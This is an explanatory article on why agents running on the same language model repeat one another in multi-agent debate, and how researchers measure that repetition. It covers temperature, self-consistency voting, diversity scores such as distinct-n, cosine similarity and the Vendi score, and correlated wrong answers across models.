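# Why language model agents repeat one another in discussion

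## What happens when copies of one model discuss a question

A large language model is a program that continues a passage of text by computing which fragments are likely to come next. An agent is one running instance of such a model, with its own instructions and message history. *Multi-Agent Large Language Models for Conversational Task-Solving* (Becker, 2024) likewise defines agents as prompted instances of a model that discuss a task. Several agents can run on the same model, and since 2023 researchers have built many systems in which such agents discuss a question before settling on an answer. The idea comes from human groups, where someone who has made a mistake may hear the correct argument from another person, and where several people may think of more ideas than one person would.

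When copies of one model discuss a question, many of their contributions repeat one another. The question may have few good answers, the model may favour a few answers out of many, or the agents may adopt each other's answers after reading them. These explanations call for different remedies, and a reader can seldom tell them apart from the transcript alone.

### How a model produces a response

A model handles text in tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks. It uses the prompt to compute a score for every token in a fixed vocabulary, which typically contains tens or hundreds of thousands of tokens. A function called softmax converts the scores into probabilities that add up to one. A part of the program called the decoder then picks one token and appends it to the text. The process repeats with the longer text until the response is complete.

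The decoder can always take the most probable token, which is greedy decoding, and under fixed conditions this gives the same response every time. Or it can sample, that is, draw a token at random in proportion to the probabilities. A setting called temperature, T, controls how even the draw is. The program divides each score z by T before it applies softmax, so that token i has the probability

p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

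Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, work through a toy case in which a customer-support agent has four possible next tokens, with scores of 2.5, 1.35, 1.0 and −1.0. The table gives the tokens' probabilities at three temperatures. The last column is the sum of the squares of the four probabilities, which is the chance that two separate draws pick the same token.

| Temperature | Look up order | Escalate case | Ask for clarification | Deny request | Two draws match |
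|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.869 | 0.087 | 0.043 | 0.001 | 0.76 |
| 1.0 | 0.637 | 0.202 | 0.142 | 0.019 | 0.47 |
| 2.0 | 0.453 | 0.255 | 0.214 | 0.079 | 0.32 |

Krishnamurthy (2026) points out in *LLMs as High-Dimensional Nonlinear Autoregressive Models with Attention* that a temperature of 1 leaves the model's learned distribution unchanged. Near zero, decoding becomes greedy, meaning it always picks the most likely token, and at very high temperatures every token becomes about equally likely. Raising the temperature makes responses more varied but, according to *From Tokens To Agents* (2026), less coherent. Each odd token is improbable, but there are so many of them that the decoder picks one often enough to spoil the text. Temperature also never changes how the options rank, so "Look up order" ranks first in all three rows.

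A response is a chain of such draws, and its probability is the product of their probabilities. The probabilities of all possible responses to a prompt make up the model's output distribution. Hydari and Iqbal calculate that a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 9.5 × 10^93 sequences of twenty tokens. Many sequences word the same idea differently, so two responses can make the same argument without sharing a sentence. The probability that a response expresses a given idea is the sum of the probabilities of all its wordings.

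Two agents with the same model, prompt and settings draw their responses from the same output distribution. Apart from small numerical differences between servers, only their labels distinguish them, since they have no differences in background or opinion. If the distribution heavily favours one idea, both agents will probably produce it without communicating. In the toy case at temperature 1, three separate draws contain at least one duplicate 86 percent of the time. Researchers use the term mode collapse when a model's output distribution concentrates on one or a few responses although many others would be acceptable; a later section covers the causes. Agents with different instructions, such as an economist and an engineer, do draw from different distributions, but how much those distributions differ has to be measured.

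### Debate and repeated voting

The standard procedure for such discussions, multi-agent debate, goes back to *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2023).

1. Each agent receives the question and answers it alone.
2. The program copies the other agents' answers into each agent's message history and asks for an updated answer.
3. The agents revise, and the program repeats the exchange for a set number of rounds.
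4. If the agents still disagree at the end, a majority vote decides, in the common version that Zeng, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *S²-MAD*, describe.

In one of Du and colleagues' transcripts, discussion leads an agent to the right answer. The two agents are asked for the total number of gems in a chest that holds 175 diamonds, 35 fewer rubies than diamonds, and twice as many emeralds as rubies. One agent sets up the wrong equation, tries some values and arrives at 225. The other correctly computes 175 + 140 + 280 = 595. After reading this, the first agent corrects the number of rubies but gets the number of emeralds wrong and answers 560. One round later it accepts 595. Even in this successful debate, the agents end up sending each other nearly identical messages.

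Du and colleagues mostly ran three agents for two rounds of debate, all on a version of GPT-3.5 from March 2023. On a hundred arithmetic problems, a single agent got 67 percent right, a majority vote among separate answers got 69 percent, and debate got 82 percent. On a hundred school mathematics problems, the figures were 77, 81 and 85 percent. Debate clearly beat voting on arithmetic, but its four-point lead on school mathematics is not a clear gain because each figure carries an uncertainty of nearly four points.

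The voting used for comparison is an older method called self-consistency, which Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022) proposed in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*. It asks one model the same question many times, has it reason step by step each time, and takes the most frequent final answer. Wang and colleagues drew 40 responses per question, at temperatures of 0.5 or 0.7, and raised the accuracy of Google's PaLM model on a set of school mathematics problems from 56.5 to 74.4 percent. They reasoned that correct solutions reach the same answer even by different routes, while mistakes lead to many different answers.

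Self-consistency samples answers independently given the question and chooses among them by how often each one repeats. Debate also starts with independent answers but then shows them to the agents, so from the second round on, the other agents' answers shift the distribution each agent samples from. Self-consistency has a different limitation. Its vote counts only final answers, so forty repetitions of one derivation carry as much weight as forty different derivations that reach the same answer.

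### The hotel laundry example

Zeng and colleagues open their paper with an example of the problem. Bob does the laundry for a hotel with 80 rooms. Every room has one comforter and two sheets, with two pillow cases for every sheet and two towels for every pillow case. The agents have to work out how many pieces Bob washes in total.

Agent 1 counts 2 + 1 + 4 + 8 = 15 pieces per room, multiplies by 80 and gets 1,200. Agent 3 does the same calculation in slightly different words. Agent 2 writes that there are twice as many pillow cases as sheets but counts only two pillow cases instead of four, and so only four towels instead of eight. It gets nine pieces per room and 720 in all.

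In the exchange that follows, agent 2 reads the same argument twice, while agents 1 and 3 each receive agent 2's answer and a copy of their own. Three of the six messages in a round therefore contain nothing new for the recipient. Because every agent reads every other agent's answer, this waste grows quickly with the size of the group. Ten agents pass 90 messages a round. Zeng and colleagues responded with a filter that withholds such duplicates, which a later section describes.

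Zeng and colleagues name two "potential factors" behind the repetition. The first is that reasoning tasks have a limited solution space, so a question may have only a few acceptable answers and a few ways to reach them. The second is that language models tend to give repetitive responses to similar inputs. Both are plausible, but Zeng and colleagues do not test them. Their experiments measure accuracy and the amount of text the agents process, neither of which could separate the two factors. For the tendency to repeat, they cite earlier work, including a well-known paper by Holtzman and colleagues on the degeneration of machine-written text. That paper is about a single text that starts repeating itself, not separate responses that resemble each other.

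The laundry problem fits either explanation, and two matching answers are not enough to show which is right. Any competent solvers would agree on the one correct answer, 1,200, but there is more than one way to reach it. Agents 1 and 3 both went room by room. They could also have totaled each item across the hotel (160 sheets, 80 comforters, 320 pillow cases and 640 towels). Perhaps most people would go room by room too, in which case the question explains the duplication, or perhaps the model has a stronger habit of doing so than people have.

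A third possible cause, which Zeng and colleagues do not list, is that agents influence one another. This probably played no part in the laundry example, where the three answers read like first-round answers and none refers to another. Influence is hard to avoid in later rounds, because the procedure asks every agent to reconsider its answer after reading the others. Du and colleagues found their agents rather "agreeable", and suspected that this came from training models to follow instructions and please human raters. Prompts that made the agents more stubborn led to longer debates and better final answers. However, when all the copies had stated a fact the same way from the start, they were hard to persuade otherwise.

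Influence can spread mistakes as easily as corrections. *Rethinking the Bounds of LLM Reasoning* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) compared several discussion procedures with a single agent, all using GPT-3.5. In the discussions, the most common error was that an agent gave up a correct answer after reading the others' answers. Averaged over three sets of problems, a three-agent debate scored 71.7 percent and the single agent 67.4 percent when the prompt contained no worked example. Adding a worked example removed the debate's advantage, and the single agent came out slightly ahead, at 75.6 percent to 73.9.

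Agents that agree quickly have not necessarily influenced one another. Becker reports that discussions often reach consensus within the first two turns and take longer on harder examples. This pattern would appear if the agents persuaded one another quickly, but also if they agreed before they started. Distinguishing the two requires comparing the agents' answers before and after the exchange.

### Agreement and redundancy

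Not all of this repetition is a fault. A viewpoint here means an answer together with the main reason for it. A contribution is redundant if it adds no answer, reason or evidence to what the group already has, so agents can agree without being redundant. If agent 3 had totalled the laundry item by item, it would have agreed with agent 1 and still given agent 2 new evidence. The total would have included 320 pillow cases, while agent 2's count implies 160, and this difference is where the error lies.

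A program can easily miss this distinction. The main version of Zeng and colleagues' software extracts the final answers and treats identical ones as similar viewpoints, so it would have discarded the item-by-item solution along with the true duplicate. This may do little harm when the answer is a single number, but when the reasons matter, it removes what a reader would most want to see.

A duplicate answer can also have some value as a vote even if it is useless as an argument. Two separately sampled answers of 1,200 show that the model tends to answer 1,200, which is the information that self-consistency collects. An agent that switches to 1,200 because it has read that answer twice adds much less information, so counting it as a third independent opinion would be a mistake.

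### An open-ended case

In arithmetic, the limited solution space seems the obvious cause of repetition. An appendix to *BILLY* (Pai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) contains an exchange that is harder to explain this way. Four agents (an environmentalist, a creative professional and two futurists) were asked to name five ways in which a book and a magazine are alike, and to be as diverse and creative as possible. They discussed the task for five rounds.

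The agents' roles changed the manner of their answers more than the content. The environmentalist began with educational value, storytelling, visual appeal, community building and sustainability. In the second round, with the other agents' lists in its message history, it repeated the same five points. Its final list replaced storytelling with "influence and impact" and kept the other four. The creative professional finished with narrative, visual appeal, curated content and community building. Both futurists finished with the headings "Narrative and Storytelling" and "Visual and Multimodal Engagement". All four agents therefore ended with visual appeal, and three of them with narrative. Pai and colleagues remark that one futurist's answers were almost indistinguishable from the creative professional's.

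The question surely allows more answers than these. Books and magazines both have editors, page numbers and copyright notices, for example. It therefore seems more likely that the model tends to produce the same few answers than that acceptable answers are scarce. Pai and colleagues read the transcript as a failure of coordination, in which the agents largely ignored one another. The environmentalist's unchanged list supports this reading, but the evidence from the futurists is less clear. One futurist started with "Narrative Structure and Storytelling" and "Visual Elements", and its headings later matched the other's word for word. It may have copied them, or the two may have produced the same headings because they had the same role and hence much the same prompt.

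Pai and colleagues recommend a method that does without discussion, and they chose this exchange to illustrate waste. They used small open models of four to eight billion parameters. The exchange shows what can happen, but not how often. The repetition was also partly due to the instructions. From the second round on, the program showed each agent the others' latest lists, repeated the question and asked for five ideas, but it never told the agent to leave out points the others had already made.

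## How to measure repetition among answers

To measure repetition, a researcher chooses what to compare, collects several responses to one prompt, scores how alike they are and compares the score with a baseline. Choices at each step can change the result substantially. Suppose a model writes ten metaphors for time, of which eight compare it to a river, one to a thief and one to a weaver.

### What to compare

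The unit of comparison can be the final answer, the main argument or the whole text. In the hotel laundry problem, two agents that reach 1,200 by different routes match on the final answer but differ in the argument. A metaphor for time likewise has an image, such as a river, and a point, such as that no moment can be kept. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, used a language model to label the image and the point in 750 metaphors for time from 15 models. The river appeared in 80.5 percent of the responses but was used to make 49 different points, so comparing images shows far more repetition than comparing points.

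Whole texts are the easiest unit to collect, but they contain headings and stock phrases that have little to do with the ideas. In *Diversity Collapse in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Chen, Tong and colleagues (2026) studied groups of agents that write research proposals. They required every proposal to have the same four parts (title, motivation, hypothesis and method sketch) so that differences in layout would affect the scores less.

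The number of responses matters because a small sample easily misses rare ideas. An idea with a 10 percent chance of appearing in each response is absent from 35 percent of samples of ten, but from only about 0.5 percent of samples of fifty. Timing also matters, because only responses collected after the agents read one another's answers can reflect influence.

### Word overlap

The simplest scores count shared words. One of them, distinct-n, takes every run of n consecutive words in a set of responses and computes

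distinct-n = number of different runs / total number of runs

One measure divides the number of different two-word runs in a set of answers by the total number of runs, so a lower value means more repetition. "Time is a river" and "Time is a thief" contain six runs, four of them different, which gives 0.67. "Time is a river" and "Hours flow like water" have no runs in common and score 1. The second pair scores as more diverse even though both sentences express the same idea, that time flows like water.

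Tevet and Berant (2020), in *Evaluating the Evaluation of Diversity in Natural Language Generation*, tested this weakness. They asked people to write five responses with different content, then to pick one of the five and rephrase it five times. For each score, they found the cut-off that best separated the varied sets from the rephrased ones. With distinct-n, 67 to 77 percent of the sets were classified correctly, depending on the task, compared with 50 percent for guessing. The figure was 79 to 90 percent for a score that uses sentence embeddings, explained below, and 81 to 95 percent for human ratings of diversity.

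Length is another problem, because longer texts reuse more common words. *Standardizing the Measurement of Text Diversity* (2024) compares full news articles with their first three sentences. It adds up distinct-n for runs of one to four words, giving a maximum score of 4. The full articles scored 2.64 and the openings 3.04. A group of talkative agents can therefore look repetitive just because it produces more text.

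### Cosine similarity

An embedding is a list of numbers, or vector, that a trained program assigns to a text. Texts with similar meanings should get vectors that point in similar directions. The cosine similarity of two vectors a and b is

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

The cosine similarity of two responses' embedding vectors is 1 if the vectors point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. The usual score for a set of n responses is the mean similarity over all n(n − 1)/2 pairs. For example, *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) collected 50 responses per model and prompt, which makes 1,225 pairs.

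Suppose that eight of ten metaphors are rivers, one is a thief and one is a weaver. Suppose also that two metaphors have a cosine similarity of 0.9 if they share an idea and 0.7 if they don't. In 28 of the 45 pairs both metaphors are rivers, and in the other 17 the ideas differ, so the mean is (28 × 0.9 + 17 × 0.7) / 45 ≈ 0.82. Ten river metaphors in looser wording, with a similarity of 0.82 between every two, would have the same mean, so the mean alone doesn't show whether all the metaphors share one idea.

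Even for a single pair of responses, cosine similarity is modest evidence that they share an idea. Schaeffer and colleagues compared pairs of responses to the same prompt after a language model had labeled the ideas in them. For the typical prompt, a pair with a shared idea had a higher cosine than a pair with different ideas about 73 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by chance.

Su, Wegmann and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings*, tested 21 scores of this general kind. They built sets of 10,000 Wikipedia sentences in which one property changed at a time: the number of topics, how evenly the sentences were spread over them, or how far apart the topics were. They checked whether each score ranked the sets correctly. Mean pairwise distance, which is one minus the mean cosine, did worse than several alternatives, and they advise against using it. Its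 performance also changed with the embedding program. Their sets were much larger and more mixed than a few dozen answers to one prompt, so the order of the scores from best to worst may differ for such answers. The performance of mean pairwise distance probably still depends on the embedding program.

### The Vendi score

Friedman and Dieng (2022), in *The Vendi Score*, proposed a score that gives the effective number of distinct items in a set. It starts from an n × n matrix of the similarities between all the responses, with ones on the diagonal, and divides every entry by n. The eigenvalues λ_1, …, λ_n of the resulting matrix are never negative and add up to one. Roughly, each shows how much of the set lies along one independent direction. The score is the exponential of their Shannon entropy, a measure of how evenly a total is spread:

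Vendi score = exp(−Σ λ_i ln λ_i)

If all n responses are identical, one eigenvalue is 1, the others are 0, and the Vendi score is 1. If all are completely distinct, every eigenvalue is 1/n and the score is n. Ecologists calculate an effective number of species in the same way, from each species' share of a population. As *Cousins Of The Vendi Score* (2023) points out, the Vendi score accounts for similarity and doesn't require known shares, unlike the ecological version.

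For the ten metaphors, the eigenvalues are 0.846, 0.054, 0.03 and seven times 0.01, and the score is 2.07. The score seems to fit one common idea and two rare ones partly by luck, because 44 percent of the entropy comes from the seven small eigenvalues, which reflect differences in wording among the river metaphors. Ten metaphors with ten different ideas would score only 3.24, because they are all about time and their cosines stay at 0.7. Reading that score as "about three ideas" would be a serious mistake.

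Chen and colleagues asked five doctoral students in AI which of two sets of research proposals was more diverse. The Vendi score agreed with the majority of students in 87 percent of the comparisons, and mean cosine distance agreed in 81 percent. The gap is too small to show which measure is better, but both are usable for comparing sets of proposals.

### Idea labels

A more direct method is to have a person or a language model read each response and name its idea. If p_i is the share of responses with idea i, then

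effective number of ideas = exp(−Σ p_i ln p_i)

With shares of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, this is 1.9. The Vendi score gives the same result if one sets the similarity to 1 for responses with the same label and to 0 for all others. (An effective number of independent votes is a different quantity, which depends on whether agents make the same errors.)

The table applies the scores to five sets of ten metaphors. Except in the loosely worded set, the cosine similarity is 0.9 between metaphors that express the same idea and 0.7 between metaphors that express different ideas.

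| Set | Ideas | Largest share | Effective number of ideas | Mean cosine | Vendi score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eight rivers, one thief, one weaver | 3 | 80% | 1.9 | 0.82 | 2.07 |
| Five rivers, five thieves | 2 | 50% | 2.0 | 0.79 | 2.19 |
| Ten rivers | 1 | 100% | 1.0 | 0.90 | 1.65 |
| Ten rivers, looser wording | 1 | 100% | 1.0 | 0.82 | 2.19 |
| Ten different ideas | 10 | 10% | 10.0 | 0.70 | 3.24 |

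Ten answers that all use the idea of a river, but in different words, can get a higher Vendi score than a set of answers with three different ideas. Labeling each answer by its idea avoids this error, but an effective number of ideas near two can mean either two equally common ideas or one dominant idea with a few rare ones. Schaeffer and colleagues therefore also report the share of answers that express the most common idea.

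Labels also depend on how finely the reader divides ideas. A tide could count as a kind of river or as a separate idea, and if it gets its own label, it counts as being as different from a river as a thief is. The reader must also decide how to count a response that contains several ideas. Of the 750 metaphor responses, 132 offered several metaphors. Counting every metaphor in those responses gives an effective number of 6.23, while the 617 responses that gave only one metaphor have an effective number of 1.86.

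The labelling seems fairly reliable for images this plain. For each of 100 responses from this set, a second labeller that saw only the texts agreed with the first on whether a river was present. But both labellers were language models, so they may make the same mistakes.

### Equivalence classes in NoveltyBench

*NoveltyBench* (Zhang, Diddee and colleagues, 2025) puts two responses in the same group unless a user who has seen one would probably benefit from seeing the other. Two stories with the same plot but different character names therefore go in the same group.

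The researchers judged 1,100 pairs of responses, trained a classifier on 1,000 of them and tested it on the other 100. A program then compares each of a model's responses in turn with one randomly chosen member of each existing class, and puts it in the first class for which the classifier reports a match. If there is no match, the response starts a new class. The score, distinct_k, is the number of classes among k responses. It is unrelated to distinct-n, which is based on words.

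The ten metaphors should yield three classes, but a more even split of four, three and three would also yield three. Classifier errors can change the count. Zhang and colleagues report the classifier's test accuracy as 79 percent in their main text and 71 percent in an appendix. If the classifier misjudged one in five pairs of river metaphors, it would put all eight rivers in a single class only about one time in five (0.8^7 = 0.21). Averages over many prompts are more reliable than the count for any one prompt, though averaging does not remove a consistent tendency to split or merge classes.

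None of the scores so far measures quality, so ten lines of gibberish would score as highly diverse. Zhang and colleagues therefore add a second score, which gives each new class points for quality and repeated classes none. Later responses count for less because the user may have stopped reading.

### Why a similarity score needs a baseline

To judge whether a mean cosine of 0.82 is high, we need to know what cosine to expect. One possible baseline is the similarity of responses to unrelated prompts, which Jiang and colleagues report is between 0.1 and 0.2. Any set of answers that stays on topic would look repetitive against this baseline. Two metaphors for time, for example, share a subject, a language, a format and probably a rough length, all of which raise the cosine whether or not the ideas match. Jiang and colleagues themselves describe the figure for unrelated prompts as a reference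 for the scale, not a matched baseline.

A stricter comparison uses responses to the same prompt that express different ideas. In the example, this same-prompt baseline is 0.7, close to what Schaeffer and colleagues measured, although how much of the reported similarity it explains is in dispute. The mean of 0.82 lies 62 percent of the way from 0.7, where no two metaphors share an idea, to 0.9, where all do. This matches the share of pairs with the same idea, 28 out of 45. The match is never this exact in real data, because cosines vary from pair to pair and those of same-idea and different-idea pairs overlap. The baseline also depends on the labels. It rises if the labeller divides one idea into several, because near-duplicates then count as different ideas. It may also reflect a style that the models share, since it comes from their own responses.

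Neither baseline shows whether it is unusual for eight answers in ten to compare time to a river. People have made that comparison since antiquity, and if eight in ten people also made it, the model would be no more repetitive than they are. Finding out requires human responses to the same prompt. Zhang and colleagues had eight members of their team answer 100 prompts and compared the results with eight responses per model. Because they all worked or studied at one institution, they expected their answers to understate human diversity. Recruiting strangers online has become difficult. Schaeffer and colleagues tried it in a small pilot, but they suspected that language models had written most of the submissions, so they did not use the results.

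A human baseline also requires choosing between one person asked repeatedly and several people asked once each. One person asked eight times for the best car will probably name the same car each time, while eight people will name several. The eight people are the better comparison for a group of agents meant to supply several opinions.

### One discussion or many

Researchers must also choose whether to compare the turns within one discussion or the results of many separate discussions. Suppose ten groups each discuss how to describe time. If every group considers rivers, thieves and weavers before settling on the river, each transcript is varied but the ten results are the same. If each group instead discusses only one image, and no two groups discuss the same one, the results are varied even though each transcript is repetitive.

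For cosine distance, there is an exact relation between the two kinds of diversity. Let D be the mean of 1 − cos over all pairs in a set, including each text paired with itself. If all vectors have length one and every group contributes the same number of texts, then

D(all texts) = average D within groups + spread of the groups' average vectors

where the spread is the mean squared distance of those averages from the overall average. Schaeffer and colleagues use this relation with models as the groups, but it holds equally for discussions. A pooled figure alone cannot show which of the two terms is responsible.

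Chen and colleagues examined repetition both within and across discussions. They ran 50 separate discussions on each of 20 topics and treated each discussion's final proposal as the unit of analysis. Within a discussion, contributions became less alike from round to round as agents elaborated on a direction they had already agreed on. Across discussions, the final proposals could still be similar, and how similar they were depended on how the group was organised. A discussion can therefore become more varied while the group heads toward much the same proposal as other groups. These results don't show that elaboration causes the similarity, because the first compares rounds and the second compares ways of organising a group.

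## When the question itself allows few answers

If a question has one right answer, agents that can answer it will repeat one another. Repeated answers are a concern only if the question allows other answers, or other ways to reach the same one.

### Agreement as evidence of a right answer

Self-consistency, which takes a model's most frequent answer, relies on mistakes being more scattered than correct answers. Ding (2026) tested this assumption in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*. Members of a graduate computer science course put each question to OpenAI models 50 times. The majority answer was right more often when more of the responses agreed, but the rank correlations were weak, between 0.20 and 0.59. In every comparison, the correlation was higher for competition mathematics, where the answer can be any whole number from 0 to 999, than for four-option science questions. Mistakes on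 the science questions can be spread over only three wrong options, though the two sets differ in other ways too.

In 77 percent of cases on the science questions, at least 80 percent of GPT-4.1's responses agreed, and the majority answer was wrong in 48 percent of those cases. In a smaller check on 48 questions, the newer Claude Opus 4.7 was wrong 36 percent of the time when its responses agreed this strongly. Ding notes that some of the questions may have faulty answer keys. Even so, when a model keeps giving one answer, that answer may be correct or may be a repeated mistake.

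### Answers and routes

How many divisors does 196 have? One agent factors the number as 2² × 7². A divisor can contain the factor 2 zero, one or two times, and the same is true of 7, so there are 3 × 3 = 9 divisors. Another agent lists the pairs that multiply to 196: 1 × 196, 2 × 98, 4 × 49, 7 × 28 and 14 × 14. Five pairs make ten numbers, but 14 appears twice, so there are nine divisors.

The question has one answer, but there are at least two ways to reach it. As in the laundry problem, solving it a second way can expose a mistake, in this case forgetting that 14 appears twice and answering 10. Two agents that both list pairs could make the same mistake.

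Whether two solutions count as different strategies is partly a matter of judgment. *Task-Dependent Evaluation of LLM Output Homogenization* (Jain, Lanchantin and colleagues, 2025) gives two solutions of 2⁸ = 4ˣ as an example of different strategies. One rewrites 4 as 2², and the other starts by taking logarithms. But the second also needs 4 = 2², and both arrive at 8 = 2x, so a stricter reader might call them the same strategy.

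### How much variety a task calls for

Jain and colleagues sort tasks into eight types and define which differences between responses matter for each type. A language model uses that definition to compare every pair of responses and groups the equivalent ones. The score is the number of groups among five responses. The table shows average scores for Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, which answered each prompt five separate times at a temperature of 1.

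| Type of task | Example | What counts as a difference | Groups among five responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| One correct answer | Largest Spanish-speaking country | A different answer (unwanted) | 2.55 |
| Many correct answers | Name one Spanish-speaking country | A different correct answer | 1.81 |
| Random choice | Roll an imaginary die | A different option | 3.21 |
| Problem with one solution | Number of divisors of 196 | A different strategy | 1.13 |
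| Practical or design problem | Design a comfortable room that uses little energy | A different answer or strategy | 2.04 |
| Encyclopedic question | Why Isaac Newton is famous | A different factual perspective | 1.22 |
| Creative writing | Tell a riddle | Different creative elements | 1.87 |
| Advice or opinion | A good Mother's Day gift | A different view | 1.40 |

Gemini and GPT-4o each gave a greater variety of answers to questions with one correct answer than to questions with many, while Claude Sonnet 4 varied little on either. Most of the single-answer questions came from a set of obscure factual questions chosen to be hard for models, so Gemini's answers probably varied because it didn't know the correct ones and was guessing.

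To check the scoring, 11 annotators judged whether 105 pairs of responses differed meaningfully. The language models' verdicts correlated with the majority judgment at 0.90 to 0.94, compared with 0.78 for embedding distance and 0.63 for a score based on shared words. However, the check left out the mathematical problems because several annotators could not follow them, so the count of strategies relies only on the language models' verdicts.

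On the same type of problem and at the same temperature, two small open models scored much higher than Gemini's 1.13, with 2.89 for Llama 3.1 8B and 4.44 for Mistral 7B. The problems may therefore allow many more strategies than Gemini uses. But the definition of a different strategy assumes that every response reaches the correct answer, and small models often don't, so some of the strategies counted for them may be failed attempts.

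The scores show how much the responses vary, but not how many acceptable responses exist. A low score for the Newton question could come from the model's habits, or from the fact that any good answer has to mention gravity and the laws of motion. (Chen and colleagues' comparison of physics, policy, creative writing and AI research tasks comes in a later section.)

### Matching wrong answers

Wrong answers are a better test, because a shortage of right answers cannot explain why two models choose the same wrong option.

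Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, applied this test to two public leaderboards. One, from Stanford, had the answers of 71 models to 14,042 four-option questions. The other, from the company Hugging Face, had the answers of 349 models to 12,032 questions, most with ten options. For each pair of models, the researchers took the questions both got wrong and calculated how often the two had chosen the same option.

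If two models each pick at random among the three wrong options of a four-option question, the second has a 1/3 chance of matching the first. On the Stanford leaderboard, the average pair matched 60 percent of the time. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, it matched 42 percent of the time, against a chance level of 12.7 percent.

Accuracy was an important predictor of how often two models matched. On the Stanford leaderboard, two models of average accuracy from different companies matched about 60 percent of the time, and two that were each one standard deviation more accurate matched about 74 percent of the time. Coming from the same company added only two percentage points there, but about seven on the other leaderboard, where sharing a base architecture added about eight. Models of similar size also matched more often.

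### Why one in three is too low

The chance level of one in three assumes that the wrong options are equally attractive, and good test writers try to prevent exactly that. Suppose the question about 196 offers 9, 10, 17 and 40. Anyone who counts five pairs and doubles the number will choose 10, whereas nothing obvious leads to 17 or 40. If the wrong options attract shares q₁, q₂ and q₃ of all wrong answers, two models that choose independently match with probability

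q₁² + q₂² + q₃²

With shares of 75, 15 and 10 percent, this is 0.5625 + 0.0225 + 0.01, or about 0.60. One fairly tempting option per question would therefore be enough to produce the whole Stanford figure, even if the models in each pair had nothing else in common. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that some wrong answers are closer to correct and may appeal more to accurate models. Accurate models also get the easy questions right, so their remaining errors may come disproportionately from questions with a tempting wrong answer.

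Models may also favour certain letters whatever the options say. Ding found that GPT-4.1 chose D only about 15 percent of the time, even after the options were shuffled. He therefore compared GPT-4.1 with Claude models against a baseline that preserves each model's letter preferences. On questions that both models in a pair missed, they chose the same wrong answer 50 to 71 percent of the time, depending on the Claude model, against a baseline of 27 to 38 percent. Each pair had only 12 to 15 such questions, and the baseline does not account for a particular question having an especially tempting wrong answer. Letter preference may matter mainly for very small models. Ali (2026), in *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, found a pattern of this kind in the errors of 24 models, but it depended on one model with about a billion parameters.

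Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, did allow for traps. They ran 38 newer models five times on each question in ten sets of problems. For each pair of models, they used the other 36 to estimate how strongly the wrong options of each question attract models in general. They then calculated

excess = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

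The excess averaged about 0.14, where 0 means no more agreement than expected and 1 means complete agreement.

The observed agreement behind this average is the share of cases with the same wrong answer among all cases in which at least one model is wrong, so it also rises when both models fail on the same questions. Suppose two models each miss 30 percent of the questions. If their errors are independent, both are wrong in 0.09 / 0.51, or 18 percent, of the cases where at least one is. If they miss exactly the same questions, that share is 100 percent. Much of the excess may therefore come from questions that are hard for both models, and the average does not show that something in the models themselves leads them to the same wrong options. The baseline also treats any habit that all 38 models share as chance, although such a habit could be what makes agents repeat one another.

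Differences between pairs are better evidence that the models contribute to the agreement, because all pairs faced the same questions but some agreed on wrong answers more than others. Tieman and Markou used a compression program to compare patterns in the models' responses to 100 unrelated open-ended prompts. The excess agreement averaged 0.167 for the pairs with the most similar patterns and 0.086 for the least similar. The questions alone would not produce this association, which was weak but had the same direction in all ten problem sets after Tieman and Markou controlled for accuracy and similarity of meaning.

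### Flawed questions and shared errors

Models can also agree on a "wrong" answer because the question is faulty. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) gave 15 models 305 four-option questions. They report that models that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87 percent of the time on average. They give no chance level and do not explain how they calculated the average, so the figure is hard to compare with the 60 percent above.

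Their review of the hardest questions found five that all 15 models missed. In two of these the correct option was "both" or "none", one required a document that the models had not received, one was ambiguous, and one concerned a point on which legal scholars disagree. Another question, which only one model answered correctly, had an option that read "thirty percent (10%)". People would probably have trouble with several of these too.

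A faulty answer key could even make good models appear to share more errors than poor ones, because the good models would agree on the true answer and all be marked wrong. This may partly explain the results of *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), though its experiment does not identify the cause. Models in the experiment judged which of two responses was better. The correlation between errors was 0.42 for leading models from different companies, but only 0.07 for a leading model and an open model.

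Models also share errors when a question has no list of options. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) covers rough numerical estimates, where a model can be wrong by any amount in either direction. Errors correlated at 0.91 between two responses from the same model and at 0.59 between responses from different models. Removing the 5.5 percent of questions that an audit flagged as possibly having a wrong answer key changed the models' average shared error by only about 5 percent, so wrong keys are not the main cause here. Misleading questions and similar training text both remain possible causes.

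We would need people's answers to the same questions to tell whether models choose the same wrong answer because the question is misleading or because they share a habit. If people who get a question wrong choose the same option as the models, the question is probably misleading. If people's wrong answers vary while the models' wrong answers match, the models share something that people don't.

### A test for a particular question

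For a question without an answer key, someone building a group of agents can estimate the room for variety directly.

1. Ask several people for as many different answers or routes as they can think of, and use a single prompt to get a long list from the model. Combine the lists.
2. Have someone who knows the subject remove unacceptable entries and merge those that differ only in wording.
3. Collect answers from the agents separately, before any discussion, and count how many entries on the list they reach.

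If only two or three entries remain after the second step and the agents give those, they are repeating one another because the question allows few answers. If many remain and the agents still give the same few, the more likely cause is the model or its instructions.

Jain and colleagues' results illustrate the second case. On questions with many correct answers, five separate responses contained on average 1.2 different answers from Claude Sonnet 4, 1.5 from GPT-4o and 1.8 from Gemini. Five random draws from twenty equally likely answers would contain on average 20 × (1 − 0.95⁵), or about 4.5, different answers. When a single prompt asked for five different answers, each model gave about five, so the models could produce other correct answers but rarely did when asked for one.

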